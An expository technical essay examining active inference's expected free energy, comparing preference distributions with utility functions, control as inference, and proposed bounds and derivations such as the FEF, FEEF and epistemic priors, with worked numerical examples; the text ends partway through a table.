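Readers of the forum LessWrong argued about this translation under a post on Friston by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who had asked which probability distribution corresponds to wanting as many paperclips as possible. One commenter answered that a utility function $U$ corresponds to a distribution proportional to $\exp(U)$. Each extra paperclip might make a world 10% more probable, or twice as probable if the agent wants paperclips more strongly. The probabilities can add up to 1 only if the number of paperclips is limited. Maximizing expected log probability would then be the same as maximizing expected utility.

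Another commenter objected that multiplying $U$ by a positive number leaves von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences unchanged but produces a different distribution. This is correct and explains the crossover at 4.34. The commenter also offered a counterexample to the claim about expected log probability. State 0 is worth 0.001 and state 1 is worth nothing. Action A leads to state 0 with probability 0.99, and action B with probability 0.5. By the commenter's calculation, A scores −2.31 and B scores −0.69, so B scores higher although A has the higher expected utility.

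That calculation averages the logarithm of the predicted probabilities over the preferred distribution. Pragmatic value instead averages log preference over the predicted outcomes, and it is higher for A by 0.00049 nats. The commenter acknowledged that swapping the distributions makes A the better choice again. The counterexample does work against risk, the divergence from the preferred distribution, which with $\beta = 1$ is 0.637 nats for A and almost zero for B. An agent that sees the state fully and minimizes $G$ would choose B unless $\beta$ were above about 1,300.

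Eli Sennesh argued in the same discussion that priors and utility functions are isomorphic, and suggested reading a preference distribution as how often the agent wants to see each outcome. A reader replied that someone who values apples at 3 and oranges at 1 wants only apples, not a mixture of 75% apples and 25% oranges. Such a person might still pay for an orange when there are no apples, but take the apple whenever both are on offer. This answers one response to the example, which asked why the person would pay for oranges. Whether an agent wants the mixture depends on the formula. With $C = (0.75, 0.25)$, an agent that maximizes expected log preference always takes the apple, while one that minimizes the divergence aims for the mixture.

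### Why an agent needs two distributions

An agent needs both a forecast of each plan's outcomes and a description of what it wants. Suppose the machine agent used $C$ for both. It would expect green with probability 0.7 whatever it did, so every plan would have zero risk and the same expected log preference, −0.611. Its preferences would then give it no reason to choose one plan over another.

Its perception would suffer too, because the more strongly it preferred a state, the less it would learn from evidence against that state. The machine's two states are equally likely and the indicator is 90% accurate, so after seeing a red light the agent should give its preferred state a probability of 0.1. If it uses a preference of 0.75 for that state as its prior belief, it arrives at 0.25 instead. With a preference of 0.99, it remains 92% sure that the machine is in the preferred state.

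Early active inference put goals into the agent's model of the world. In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) replaced cost functions with prior beliefs about how states change. The agent expects to move through states in a way that keeps costs low, and it acts to make its observations fit this expectation. But to tell which action would fulfil the belief, it needs a separate record of how each action would affect its next observation. The agent in *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) explicitly compares the states it can attain with the states it desires, and believes that its actions minimize the divergence between them. The paper lists optimism bias among the consequences of this formulation.

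An agent can compute $G$ without expecting to get what it wants, because $G$ keeps the forecasts in $Q$ separate from the preferences in $P_C$. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless describes active inference as "contaminating" an accurate model of the world with values.

### Conditioning on success

Control as inference, a family of methods from reinforcement learning, also turns choice into a problem of inference, but it leaves the model of the world alone and adds a yes-or-no variable for success. The reward of an outcome sets the probability of success given that outcome:

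$$P(\text{success}\mid o) = \exp(r(o)),\qquad r(o)\le 0$$

The agent then infers which action it probably took, given that it succeeded. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) contrasts two separate likelihoods, one for perception and one for reward, with a single biased model.

Gottwald and Braun explain that the extra variable helps the agent account for whether a goal is realistic, which it ignores if it just draws a goal from its desired distribution and infers which action leads there. Suppose an agent gives a jackpot a desired probability of 0.6, a comfortable income 0.3 and nothing 0.1. A lottery ticket wins the jackpot 1% of the time and otherwise yields nothing, while a job always yields the comfortable income. If the agent draws goals and initially considers both actions equally likely, it buys the ticket 70% of the time, since only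 the ticket can lead to the jackpot or to nothing. If it instead treats each outcome's desired probability as the chance that the outcome counts as success, and conditions on success, the ticket succeeds with probability 0.105 and the job with probability 0.3, so it buys the ticket only 26% of the time.

Conditioning on success is still not the same as maximizing expected reward, because it averages $\exp(r)$ instead of $r$. For example, a sure outcome with $r = -1$ has the same expected reward as a fair coin toss between $r = 0$ and $r = -2$. But the coin toss succeeds with probability 0.57 and the sure outcome with probability 0.37, so the agent favours the coin toss. Wishful prediction can also return, because the probability that the coin landed on the good side, given success, is 0.88. An agent that used this as its forecast would treat a fair coin as biased in its favour.

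Millidge and colleagues describe the standard safeguard: assuming that the agent can influence events only through its actions. The agent's beliefs about what follows each action then stay fixed at its model's predictions, and the reward term becomes an ordinary expected reward. Control as inference still lacks the expected information gain in $G$. It explores because it includes a term that favours randomness in the agent's actions.

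Gottwald and Braun show that the two approaches can coincide. One version of active inference multiplies the desired distribution directly into the model of the world, without using $G$. This version is control as inference with $\ln C$ as the reward.

### Are priors and utilities interchangeable?

Friston and his co-authors use the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, to argue more generally for replacing utilities with priors. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. As Friston, Adams and Montague state the theorem, any admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for at least one pair of a prior and a cost function. They add that different pairs can produce the same decisions. Friston and Ao conclude that cost functions "can be treated as priors" when decisions involve inferred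 states.

For example, two commuters can make the same choices about taking an umbrella when only one of them expects rain, so their choices don't reveal which one does. Suppose the first gives rain a probability of 0.2, and assigns a loss of 8 to getting wet and 1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day. The second gives rain a probability of two thirds and assigns both mistakes a loss of 1. For each of them, leaving the umbrella at home has twice the expected loss of taking it. They will also respond identically to any weather forecast, provided they agree on how reliable it is, because the forecast multiplies the odds of rain by the same factor for both.

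But the exchange works only within a given set of decisions. If someone offers both commuters an even-money bet on rain, the second accepts and the first declines, assuming that money is worth the same to them in wet and dry weather. The theorem also still requires a cost function. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* uses a version in which, for any admissible rule and cost function, some prior makes the decisions optimal. That prior describes how the world is, such as whether it will rain, whereas the preference distribution describes what the agent wants to happen. The formula $C \propto \exp(\beta R)$ constructs the preference distribution without Wald's theorem.

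Friston, Adams and Montague go further and claim that some priors correspond to no value function. They argue that a value function of states can specify movement towards better states, but not the circular part of a movement such as walking or handwriting. This is a limitation of value functions defined on single states. A utility function can be defined on whole movements, and the logarithm of a prior over movements is one such function.

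Gershman asks why utility should have anything to do with probability. For someone born into poverty, going without basic goods is highly probable but still bad. He considers one possible answer, that evolution gave organisms the belief that harmful states are improbable because ancestors who spent much time in them left fewer descendants. He leaves open whether this is reasonable, and regards it as an empirical question whether the beliefs and preferences people reveal in their behaviour coincide. If they do not, the person in poverty needs both an accurate forecast and the evolved "belief", which serves as a utility function.

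The preference distribution $C$ also does not behave like a belief. In standard active inference, as Kandemir and Çelikok note, inference does not update it. Suppose the machine agent's preference for green were an ordinary belief based on seven green lights and three red ones. After 90 more red lights, it would fall from 0.7 to 0.07, and the agent would have come to want red. Keeping $C$ fixed prevents this, but then evidence about what happens does not affect $C$, which is how one would expect a utility function to behave.

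Gottwald and Braun observe that economists usually restrict utility functions enough to identify them from choices, and that the difference between utilities and desired distributions starts to disappear once utility means little more than a log probability. They think whether preferences are called utilities matters less than how each theory combines goals with predictions.

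## Is expected free energy a bound on model evidence?

Treating log preference as a utility function explains why an active inference agent seeks preferred outcomes, but not why it values information. Proponents argue that the information term in $G$ follows from minimizing free energy once an agent has to plan ahead, and is not an extra reward.

### The original argument

The argument begins with the free energy principle, the claim that anything that maintains itself over time behaves as if it minimizes variational free energy. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) traces this claim to an informal argument about living things. An organism survives only in a narrow range of states, so the distribution of its states must have low entropy. Entropy is average surprise. The organism cannot compute surprise, so it minimizes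 an upper bound on it instead.

Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, extend this to planning with a reductio ad absurdum:

1. A creature minimizes free energy, and its actions fulfil its prior beliefs about what it will do.
2. Suppose it does not expect to choose plans that minimize free energy.
3. It will then infer, and carry out, plans that do not minimize free energy.
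4. It is therefore not a creature that minimizes free energy, which contradicts the first step.

The creature must therefore believe that it will choose the plans with the lowest expected free energy. *Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference* calls this the only self-consistent prior belief about plans. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* still derives planning from the assumption that agents choose the actions they expect will minimize variational free energy in the future.

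Parr and Friston show that variational free energy gives little help in defining the free energy of an observation that nobody has made yet, because future observations drop out of the formula. What remains only penalizes believing in future states that the agent's model does not predict, and preferences over outcomes play no part. They call this result unsatisfying and replace it with $G$, which they define rather than derive. The reductio therefore supports $G$ only if $G$ is the right measure of future free energy.

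### What the bound is supposed to bound

Model evidence is the probability $P(o)$ that a model gives to an observation, and surprise is minus its logarithm. For observations still to come, expected surprise is an average over the agent's predictions:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}[\ln C(o)]$$

The evidence now comes from the preference distribution, because $P_C$ has replaced the agent's ordinary model. Evidence ordinarily measures how well a model predicted what happened, whereas $C(o)$ measures how much the agent wants the outcome $o$. If utility is log preference, the expression above is negative expected utility, so asking whether $G$ bounds the expected model evidence means asking whether a low $G$ guarantees a high expected utility.

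### The Free Energy of the Future

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues set two conditions for any quantity that extends variational free energy to the future. It must be a divergence between the agent's approximate posterior and its generative model, so that minimizing it improves the agent's beliefs. It must also be an upper bound on expected surprise. Otherwise, an agent could minimize it without minimizing surprise, which would violate the free energy principle.

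Their candidate, the Free Energy of the Future (FEF), keeps the terms of variational free energy and averages them over predicted observations:

$$\text{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s\mid o,\pi) - \ln P_C(o,s)\big]$$

To see that it is an upper bound, write the preference model as $C(o)\,P_C(s\mid o)$, where the second factor is the belief about states that this model would assign after each observation. Then

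$$\text{FEF}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\ln C(o)] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,P_C(s\mid o)]\big]$$

A divergence cannot be negative, so the FEF is never lower than negative expected utility.

The formula for $G$ differs only in its first term, which contains the agent's belief before the observation, $Q(s\mid\pi)$, instead of its belief afterwards. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

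$$\text{FEF}(\pi) - G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln Q(s\mid o,\pi) - \ln Q(s\mid\pi)\big] = I(s;o)$$

So $G$ is the FEF minus the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term is "present by construction" and does not come from variational inference.

With exact posteriors and the usual preference model, $G$ equals negative expected utility minus information gain. Information gain is never negative, so the subtraction also makes $G$ a lower bound on negative expected utility, when it was meant to be an upper bound. In the machine example, switching from staying to looking lowers $G$ from 0.696 to 0.412 but raises negative expected utility from 0.696 to 0.780. A $G$ of 0.5 guarantees only that negative expected utility is at least 0.5, whereas an FEF of 0.5 would guarantee that it is at most 0.5.

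Millidge and colleagues say that one should maximize a lower bound to make it tight. This reasoning applies poorly to planning. In perception, the surprise of the observation is fixed while the agent adjusts its beliefs, so the gap between free energy and surprise measures the error in those beliefs. Changing the plan, however, alters both $G$ and the expected utility. The 0.368-nat gap for looking is information the agent expects to gain, and better inference would not remove it.

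### When the posterior is wrong

The direction of the bound depends on exact inference, because an approximate posterior adds its expected divergence from the true one, the posterior error, to $G$:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\ln C(o)] + \text{posterior error} - \text{information gain}$$

If the error exceeds the information gain, $G$ is an upper bound after all.

Suppose the machine agent underreacts to the 90% accurate indicator. After seeing a light, it should give the indicated state a probability of 0.9. If it gives only 0.6, its posterior error is 0.311 nats and its information gain, measured by its own beliefs, is 0.020 nats. $G$ is then 1.071, above the negative expected utility of 0.780. If it gives 0.8, the error is 0.044, the gain is 0.193 and $G$ is 0.632, below the negative expected utility. The two quantities are equal when the agent gives the indicated state a probability of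 about 0.73.

Millidge and colleagues expect $G$ to be an upper bound only rarely, since inference reduces the error while the agent seeks out information. $G$ would then work as intended mainly early on, when the agent's beliefs are poor. They accept that information gain may fall to zero as the agent learns, leaving $G$ close to negative expected utility, and that the early exploration may be worthwhile. But this defence applies to any exploration bonus and does not show that free energy minimization requires one.

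### Attempts to recover the bound

One attempt to show that $G$ is an upper bound on negative expected utility repeats the proof for the FEF with the agent's prior belief about states in place of its posterior. This gives an upper bound that averages the same expression as $G$, but treats states and observations as independent. For the 90% accurate indicator, this bound is 1.291, whereas $G$, which averages over the joint distribution, is 0.412. Equating the two requires assuming that observations are independent of states, which leaves no information to gain. Millidge and colleagues find a similar problem in an earlier proof by Thomas Parr, which assumes that the observation doesn't change the agent's beliefs.

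Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, reaches the same conclusion about the usual justification of $G$. That justification combines two approximations: that an observation leaves beliefs about states unchanged, and that the generative model is the agent's posterior multiplied by its preferences over observations. Together they make states and observations independent, so the information term they are supposed to justify would be zero. Without either approximation, Kenny obtains the risk over states plus the entropy of the predicted observations, which is the FEF for an agent with preferences over states. Later derivations of $G$ start from different premises.

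### Does free energy minimization discourage curiosity?

Millidge and colleagues also make a stronger claim. They split the FEF into

$$\text{FEF}(\pi) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}[\ln \tilde p(o\mid s)] + I(s;o)$$

where $\tilde p(o\mid s)$ is a likelihood biased towards preferred observations. Information gain now has a plus sign, and an agent minimizing the FEF would apparently seek reward while exploring as little as possible. They conclude that the natural extension of free energy discourages exploration.

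The comparison with $G$ uses two different factorizations of the preference model. For the FEF, they multiply the biased likelihood by the agent's forecast of the state. For $G$, they multiply preferences over observations by the agent's posterior. The paper states both factorizations, but its conclusion about exploration depends on the change from one to the other. If we use the factorization for $G$ in both places, $P_C(o,s) = C(o)\,Q(s\mid o,\pi)$, the posteriors cancel and

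$$\text{FEF}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\ln C(o)]$$

The FEF is then exactly negative expected utility. An appendix to the paper contains the same result, that only the log evidence remains if the approximate posterior is correct. An agent that minimizes this FEF neither seeks nor avoids information for its own sake.

The penalty disappears because informative observations are also easier to predict from the state. The 90% accurate indicator and an unrelated light that is green half the time both have an FEF of 0.780. For the unrelated light, all of this comes from the likelihood term. For the indicator, the likelihood term is 0.422 lower, at 0.358, but the divergence between the posterior and the preference model's prior over states adds the same amount back.

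A real penalty appears if the preference model treats states and observations as unrelated, so that $P_C(o,s) = C(o)\,Q(s\mid\pi)$. But changing the preference model also changes $G$:

| Preference model | FEF of looking | $G$ of looking | FEF and $G$ of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C(o)\,Q(s\mid o,\pi)$ | 0.780 | 0.412 | 0.696 |
| $C(o)\,Q(s\mid\pi)$ | 1.148 | 0.780 | 0.696 |

In the first row, $G$ rewards information and the FEF is neutral, while in the second row $G$ is neutral and the FEF penalizes information. $G$ and the FEF always differ by exactly the information gain, so no single preference model can give $G$ the full bonus and the FEF the full penalty.

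The claim that free energy minimization discourages curiosity therefore does not hold for the preference model that gives $G$ its usual two terms. The more basic criticism still holds, because $G$ is not the variational free energy that the agent expects in the future, and extending variational free energy to the future does not produce $G$'s information term. With exact inference, minimizing this extended free energy maximizes expected utility, with log preference as the utility.

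Millidge and colleagues do not object to using $G$ in practice. They see its lack of special status as an opportunity to try other objectives, including other measures of curiosity. They also suspect that an optimal account of exploration would have to connect several time steps, so that information gained now can improve later choices. Their derivations treat each time step separately.

### The Free Energy of the Expected Future

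Their own replacement starts from the idea that an agent should make what it predicts resemble what it wants. The Free Energy of the Expected Future (FEEF) is the divergence between the full predicted and preferred distributions:

$$\text{FEEF}(\pi) = D[Q(o,s\mid\pi)\,\|\,P_C(o,s)] = \mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[D[P(o\mid s)\,\|\,C(o)]\big] - I(s;o)$$

The second expression uses the same preference model as $G$ and has the same information term. But its first term is negative expected utility minus the ambiguity, so

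$$\text{FEEF}(\pi) = G(\pi) - \text{ambiguity} = \text{risk}$$

$G$ subtracts from negative expected utility only the part of the observations' entropy that carries information about the state, while the FEEF subtracts all of it. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) likewise finds that when the agent's beliefs include the likelihood of future observations, the result is a proper variational free energy, but the ambiguity term cancels.

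| Objective | Look | Stay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative expected utility | 0.780 | 0.696 | Stay |
| $G$ | 0.412 | 0.696 | Look |
| FEEF | 0.087 | 0.023 | Stay |

Agents minimizing the FEEF need not explore in the same way as those minimizing $G$, although Millidge and colleagues say they necessarily will because the information terms are identical. In the machine example, the information term for looking is still 0.368 nats, but the FEEF also rewards noise, and the unrelated light is noisier than the indicator. Millidge and colleagues describe this reward as an additional exploratory term, but it can make a random signal score as well as an informative one. If the agent has no preference between green and red, a perfect indicator and a random light both have an FEEF of zero, whereas $G$ is $\ln 2$ lower for the indicator.

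The difference disappears when the agent sees the state exactly, because ambiguity is then zero. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) applies the FEEF to a learning agent and includes the parameters of the agent's model in the divergence. The agent chooses a plan with probability proportional to $\exp(-\text{FEEF})$.

The FEEF is theoretically attractive mainly because it can cover both perception and planning with one formula. Once an observation has arrived, its predicted distribution puts all the probability on what the agent saw. If the agent also has no preferences about the present, which it cannot change, the FEEF becomes ordinary variational free energy. $G$ does not, so an agent that plans with $G$ needs a separate objective for perception. Millidge and colleagues suggest one could argue from this that the free energy principle requires the FEEF.

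*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) generalizes the comparison to a distinction between evidence objectives, which maximize expected log preference, and divergence objectives, which match predicted outcomes to preferred ones. In a simulation with a two-peaked preference distribution, the evidence objective concentrated predictions in a narrow spike at the higher peak, while the divergence objective reproduced both peaks.

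The paper uses divergence objectives to explain probability matching, in which people choose an option that pays off 10% of the time on about 10% of trials, even though the alternative pays off 90% of the time. Someone who chooses this way receives a reward 82% of the time. If reward is the only outcome that matters, minimizing divergence produces this behaviour only when the preference distribution $C$ gives reward a probability of 0.82. If $C$ gives it 0.95, the agent always takes the better option.

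The same paper says that $G$ is an upper bound on the divergence only if information gain exceeds the entropy of the observations. Its own equation implies the reverse condition, which always holds for discrete observations with exact posteriors. For such problems, with the usual preference model,

$$\text{risk} \;\le\; G \;\le\; -\,\mathbb{E}[\ln C(o)]$$

The gap on the left is ambiguity, and the gap on the right is information gain. A low $G$ therefore guarantees that the predicted distribution of outcomes is close to the preferred one, but not that expected utility is high.

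### Generalized free energy

Parr and Friston had already tried to give perception and planning a single objective. Their generalized free energy treats future observations as hidden variables about which the agent has beliefs. It also puts preferences directly into the generative model, by multiplying the likelihood by $C(o)$. For a future time step, leaving out a normalizing factor as they do, it is

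$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{G}(\pi) &= \text{complexity} + \text{risk} + \text{ambiguity}\\ &= \text{complexity} - I(s;o) - \mathbb{E}[\ln C(o)]\end{aligned}$$

Complexity measures how far the agent's beliefs about future states depart from its model's predictions. The agent can become more optimistic about the future, but this increases complexity. If its beliefs match the model's predictions, complexity is zero and $\mathcal{G}$ equals $G$. Parr and Friston call $\mathcal{G}$ the "free energy of the expected future", but unlike the FEEF, it includes ambiguity.

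This formulation no longer needs to assume separately that the agent expects to minimize $G$, but the information term still depends on how Parr and Friston construct the functional. They average over the joint distribution of states and observations but subtract the entropy of each separately. An ordinary variational free energy would subtract their joint entropy, which is smaller than the sum of the two entropies by $I(s;o)$. With complexity at zero and the normalizing factor still omitted, the ordinary version would equal negative expected utility. Generalized free energy is therefore lower by the information gain, just as $G$ is lower than the FEF.

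Gottwald and Braun point out that minimizing this functional does not correspond to Bayesian inference. In their one-step example, minimizing a variational free energy with the normalized model would return the agent's initial probabilities for its actions, because no new observation has arrived.

$\mathcal{G}$ is an upper bound on expected surprise only if complexity is at least as large as the information gain. Parr and Friston say it is an upper bound because a divergence cannot be negative, but their formula subtracts one of the divergences, the mutual information. When the machine agent looks without distorting its beliefs, complexity is zero and $\mathcal{G}$ is 0.412, well below the expected surprise of 0.780. Parr and Friston acknowledge that the preference distribution in this model is no longer the model evidence, only a prior that contributes to it.

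*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) offers a bound that does hold for discrete observations. Generalized free energy is at least as large as risk, because neither complexity nor ambiguity can be negative. The paper presents this bound as a way to comply with Bayesian decision theory. But in decision theory, risk means expected loss, which can rank plans differently from the divergence that the paper calls risk.

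Parr and Friston compared $G$ with generalized free energy in a version of the T-maze with ten possible plans and a 90% chance of reward in the correct arm. Both agents visited the cue first and then went to the correct arm. Before the first move, however, the agent using $G$ expected to remain at the cue, while the agent using generalized free energy expected to end up in one of the arms that might contain the reward.

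## Can expected free energy be derived from free energy minimization?

Averaging variational free energy over future observations does not produce the information term in $G$, so proponents have looked for other derivations. One comes from physics and treats $G$ as a description of how organisms behave. Another adds terms to the agent's model so that minimizing variational free energy also favours plans with low $G$.

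### Paths of least action

A system is in a steady state when the probabilities of its states no longer change, although the system itself may keep moving. A healthy person's temperature, for example, rises and falls during the day but stays within the same narrow range. The physical argument concerns how such a system is most likely to behave. The action of a path here means minus the logarithm of the path's probability, so the path of least action is the most likely one. The argument is meant to show that the action of an organism's behaviour equals its $G$.

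If this is right, the objection that $G$ is not an upper bound on expected surprise no longer applies. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* accepts that expected free energy "is not a bound" and identifies it with the action instead.

An appendix to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* contains an early version of the argument. It says a system reaches a steady state if the distribution of its final states does not depend on its initial observations, and proves that this happens exactly when the surprise of a plan equals, on average, the plan's Gibbs energy. Gibbs energy has an adjustable parameter and becomes $G$ when that parameter is 1, so reaching a steady state is not enough to single out $G$.

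Barp, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents*, derive active inference agents from the information geometry of decision-making. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, give a short proof that does not need a steady state. They divide the world into external states $s$, observations $o$ and actions $a$, where each letter stands for a whole path through time. Leaving out the agent's history, on which every probability depends, the rules of probability give

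$$-\ln P(a) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(s\mid a) - \ln P(s,o)\big]}_{G(a)} + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(o\mid s,a) - \ln P(a\mid s,o)\big]$$

where both averages run over $P(s,o\mid a)$. The first average has the form of $G$, with $P(s\mid a)$ as the forecast and $P(s,o)$ as the preference distribution. The proof then needs a reason for the second average to be zero.

### The precise agent

Da Costa and colleagues call an agent precise if it responds deterministically to its environment. For such an agent, a sufficiently detailed external path determines both the agent's observations and its actions. Both probabilities in the second average therefore equal 1, so their logarithms are zero and $G(a) = -\ln P(a)$. The proof also assumes that the set of possible paths is countable.

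The case for this assumption is that people and animals are large enough to obey classical mechanics. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* limits the result to organisms described coarsely enough for classical mechanics to apply. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* answers the objection that neurons are noisy by arguing that averaging over thousands of them removes most of the noise.

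However, an external path that fixes every observation leaves no ambiguity, so $G$ reduces to risk over states. The proof therefore does not explain why an agent should avoid ambiguous observations.

Without the assumption, the action and $G$ can differ, as they do for the machine with the 90% accurate indicator. Suppose the external state includes both the machine's state and which light the agent is watching, and the agent looks at the indicator half the time. Looking has an action of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. Its risk is also 0.693, but its ambiguity of 0.325 raises $G$ to 1.018. Staying has the same action, but its $G$ is 1.366. The agent does both equally often, although looking has the lower $G$. A modeller could restore the equality by adding whatever causes the indicator's errors to the external state, but the ambiguity would then vanish.

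Real sensors are noisy relative to any model an agent could use. Many active inference programs also choose plans at random, with probabilities that depend on $G$. Such a program is precise only if the modeller counts its random number generator as part of the environment.

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* uses a weaker condition. Given the external path, the agent's observations and actions must determine each other. Ambiguity can then be positive, but it must equal the uncertainty about the agent's actions given the external path. An agent that sees a green or red light could meet this condition by pressing a different button for each color. It could not meet it by doing the same thing either way, because its actions would not reveal which light it saw.

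Da Costa and colleagues illustrate their theory with a T-shaped maze where one top arm pays $1,000 and the other costs $1,000. The agent starts in the middle and can stay there, enter either arm, or visit a cue that shows which arm pays. According to the paper, it visits the cue because staying is more ambiguous and the arms are riskier. But the state consists of the agent's location and the reward's location, which together determine every observation, so no location is ambiguous. The arms are also no riskier under the definition of risk used in $G$, because their log preferences of +1,000 and −1,000 average to the same value as the neutral locations, and every first move leaves the same uncertainty about the state. All four moves therefore have the same $G$ when scored one step at a time.

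### Where the preferences come from

Even for a precise agent, the proof uses an unusual preference distribution. In a normal active inference model, the modeller chooses this distribution to specify what the agent wants, but in the proof $P(s,o)$ is the probability of what actually happens, given how the agent already behaves.

Suppose 80% of days are dry, and a commuter walks on dry days and takes the bus on wet ones. Walking has a probability of 0.8, so its action (negative log probability) is 0.22 nats. Its $G$ is also 0.22 nats, because walking implies a dry day with certainty, and that is the divergence of certainty from the 80% base rate. Taking the bus has an action and a $G$ of 1.61 nats. The proof works, but the "preference" of 0.8 for dry weather is just the frequency of dry days. The proof would work equally well for a commuter who walked only in the rain, and the bus would then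 have the lower $G$.

The forecast $P(s\mid a)$ is also unusual because it reflects everything one could infer from the action, including the action's causes. The commuter's walking is evidence of dry weather but does not cause it. To plan, an agent needs to know what its actions would cause.

Da Costa and colleagues regard this generality as a strength. They say any reinforcement learning agent meeting their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences. This would include a precise agent that maximizes expected utility. Its implicit preferences would reflect how often it ends up in each situation, and these frequencies need not match its utilities. The proof therefore cannot show that an agent with a given preference distribution $C$ will or should minimize the $G$ computed from $C$.

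*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* similarly concedes that the principle as a whole is almost tautological, and compares it to the principle of least action, which does not explain how to throw a ball. On this view, evidence could refute a specific model of an organism but not the principle itself.

### Epistemic priors

The second derivation keeps variational free energy as the objective and changes the model. Bert de Vries, Wouter Nuijten and colleagues proposed it in the 2025 version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, and Nuijten, Thijs van de Laar and de Vries revised and tested it in the 2026 version. They start with a model $P$ that has unknown parameters $\theta$, and multiply it by preferences over states, $C(s)$. They then multiply it by three further factors, which they call epistemic priors:

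$$\begin{aligned}\tilde p(\pi) &\propto \exp\big(H[Q(s\mid\pi)]\big)\\ \tilde p(s) &\propto \exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{Q(\theta\mid s)}\,H[Q(o\mid s,\theta)]\big)\\ \tilde p(o,s) &\propto \exp\big(D[Q(\theta\mid o,s)\,\|\,Q(\theta\mid s)]\big)\end{aligned}$$

The first favours plans that could lead to many different states, the second favours states with predictable observations, and the third favours observations that teach the agent about the parameters. The variational free energy of the enlarged model is then

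$$F[Q] = \mathbb{E}_{Q(\pi)}[G(\pi)] + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ln\frac{Q(o,s,\theta,\pi)}{P(o,s,\theta,\pi)}\right]}_{\text{complexity}} + \text{constant}$$

where $G$ is risk over states plus ambiguity, minus novelty.

Without the epistemic priors, the free energy is complexity minus expected utility, where utility is the log preference. Free energy contains the negative logarithm of the model, so each prior included in the model adds its own negative logarithm. The first prior subtracts the entropy of the predicted states, which turns negative expected utility into risk. The others add ambiguity and subtract novelty. Each prior is therefore the exponential of a missing term of $G$, with that term's sign reversed.

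In the machine example, suppose the agent's preferences assign probability 0.75 to one of the machine's states. Neither looking nor staying affects the machine, so without epistemic priors the two actions are equally probable. The epistemic prior over states gives a weight of $e^{-0.325}$, or 0.72, to being in front of the indicator, and $e^{-0.673}$, or 0.51, to being in front of the unrelated light. With this prior, the agent looks with probability 0.59 if its forecasts match its model.

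De Vries and colleagues note that similar derivations apply to preferences over observations. Multiplying the model by the exponential of the information gained from each observation gives the version of $G$ with pragmatic and epistemic value. Seeing the indicator is informative, so it would get a weight of $e^{0.368}$, or 1.44.

### Are these ordinary priors?

A prior normally describes what an agent believes before it makes an inference, but epistemic priors depend on $Q$, the result of the inference. The 2026 version acknowledges that this creates a fixed-point problem, in which the agent looks for a belief that minimizes free energy under priors computed from that same belief. It defends this dependence by arguing that the value of information depends on how observations would change beliefs, so any prior that encodes this value must refer to those beliefs.

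The dependence also affects the constant in the result. Turning the first prior into probabilities requires dividing by a sum over plans, and that sum depends on the forecasts in $Q$. De Vries and colleagues say that normalizing does not change where the minimum lies. This is true if each plan's forecast is fixed, but it can fail when the agent also adjusts its forecasts.

Suppose an agent's only plan is to toss a fair coin and see the result, and the agent prefers heads with probability 0.9. Minimizing $G$ plus complexity makes it expect heads with probability 0.75, a compromise between its model and its preferences. A normalized prior over a single plan is always 1 and has no effect, so minimizing the free energy with that prior gives 0.9, the ordinary posterior when the preferences are part of the model. Both forecasts are too optimistic, since the model alone gives 0.5.

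### From inference to planning

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, replace the epistemic priors with explicit entropy terms. Let $H(x\mid y)$ be the average entropy of $x$ once $y$ is known. Their first theorem is an identity between the free energy with epistemic priors, $F_{\text{epi}}$, and the free energy with preferences alone, $F_{\text{pref}}$:

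$$F_{\text{epi}}[Q] = F_{\text{pref}}[Q] + \sum_t\big[\,2H(o_t\mid s_t,\theta) - H(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t) - H(o_t\mid s_t)\,\big]$$

The prior over plans contributes the entropy of the transitions between states. One copy of $H(o_t\mid s_t,\theta)$ is ambiguity, and the other combines with $-H(o_t\mid s_t)$ to give minus the novelty. If the agent knows the parameters, the two observation terms reduce to ambiguity.

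Even with these terms, the result is not yet a planning method, because inference treats future actions as uncertain events, whereas a planner can count on choosing them well. Suppose an agent knows the reward for every button in two rooms of ten buttons each. In the first room, one button gives 0 and the rest give −5. In the second, every button gives −1. If the buttons are equally probable, inference assigns the second room a probability of 0.78, because most buttons in the first give −5. A planner would enter the first room and press the button that gives 0.

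Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues had corrected this in 2024 by adding the entropy of the actions given the preceding states. Nuijten and colleagues combine that correction with their own and arrange the resulting methods in a sequence:

| Method | Terms added to $F_{\text{pref}}$ at each step |
|---|---|
| Marginal inference | None |
| Cross-entropy planning | $H(a_t\mid s_{t-1})$ |
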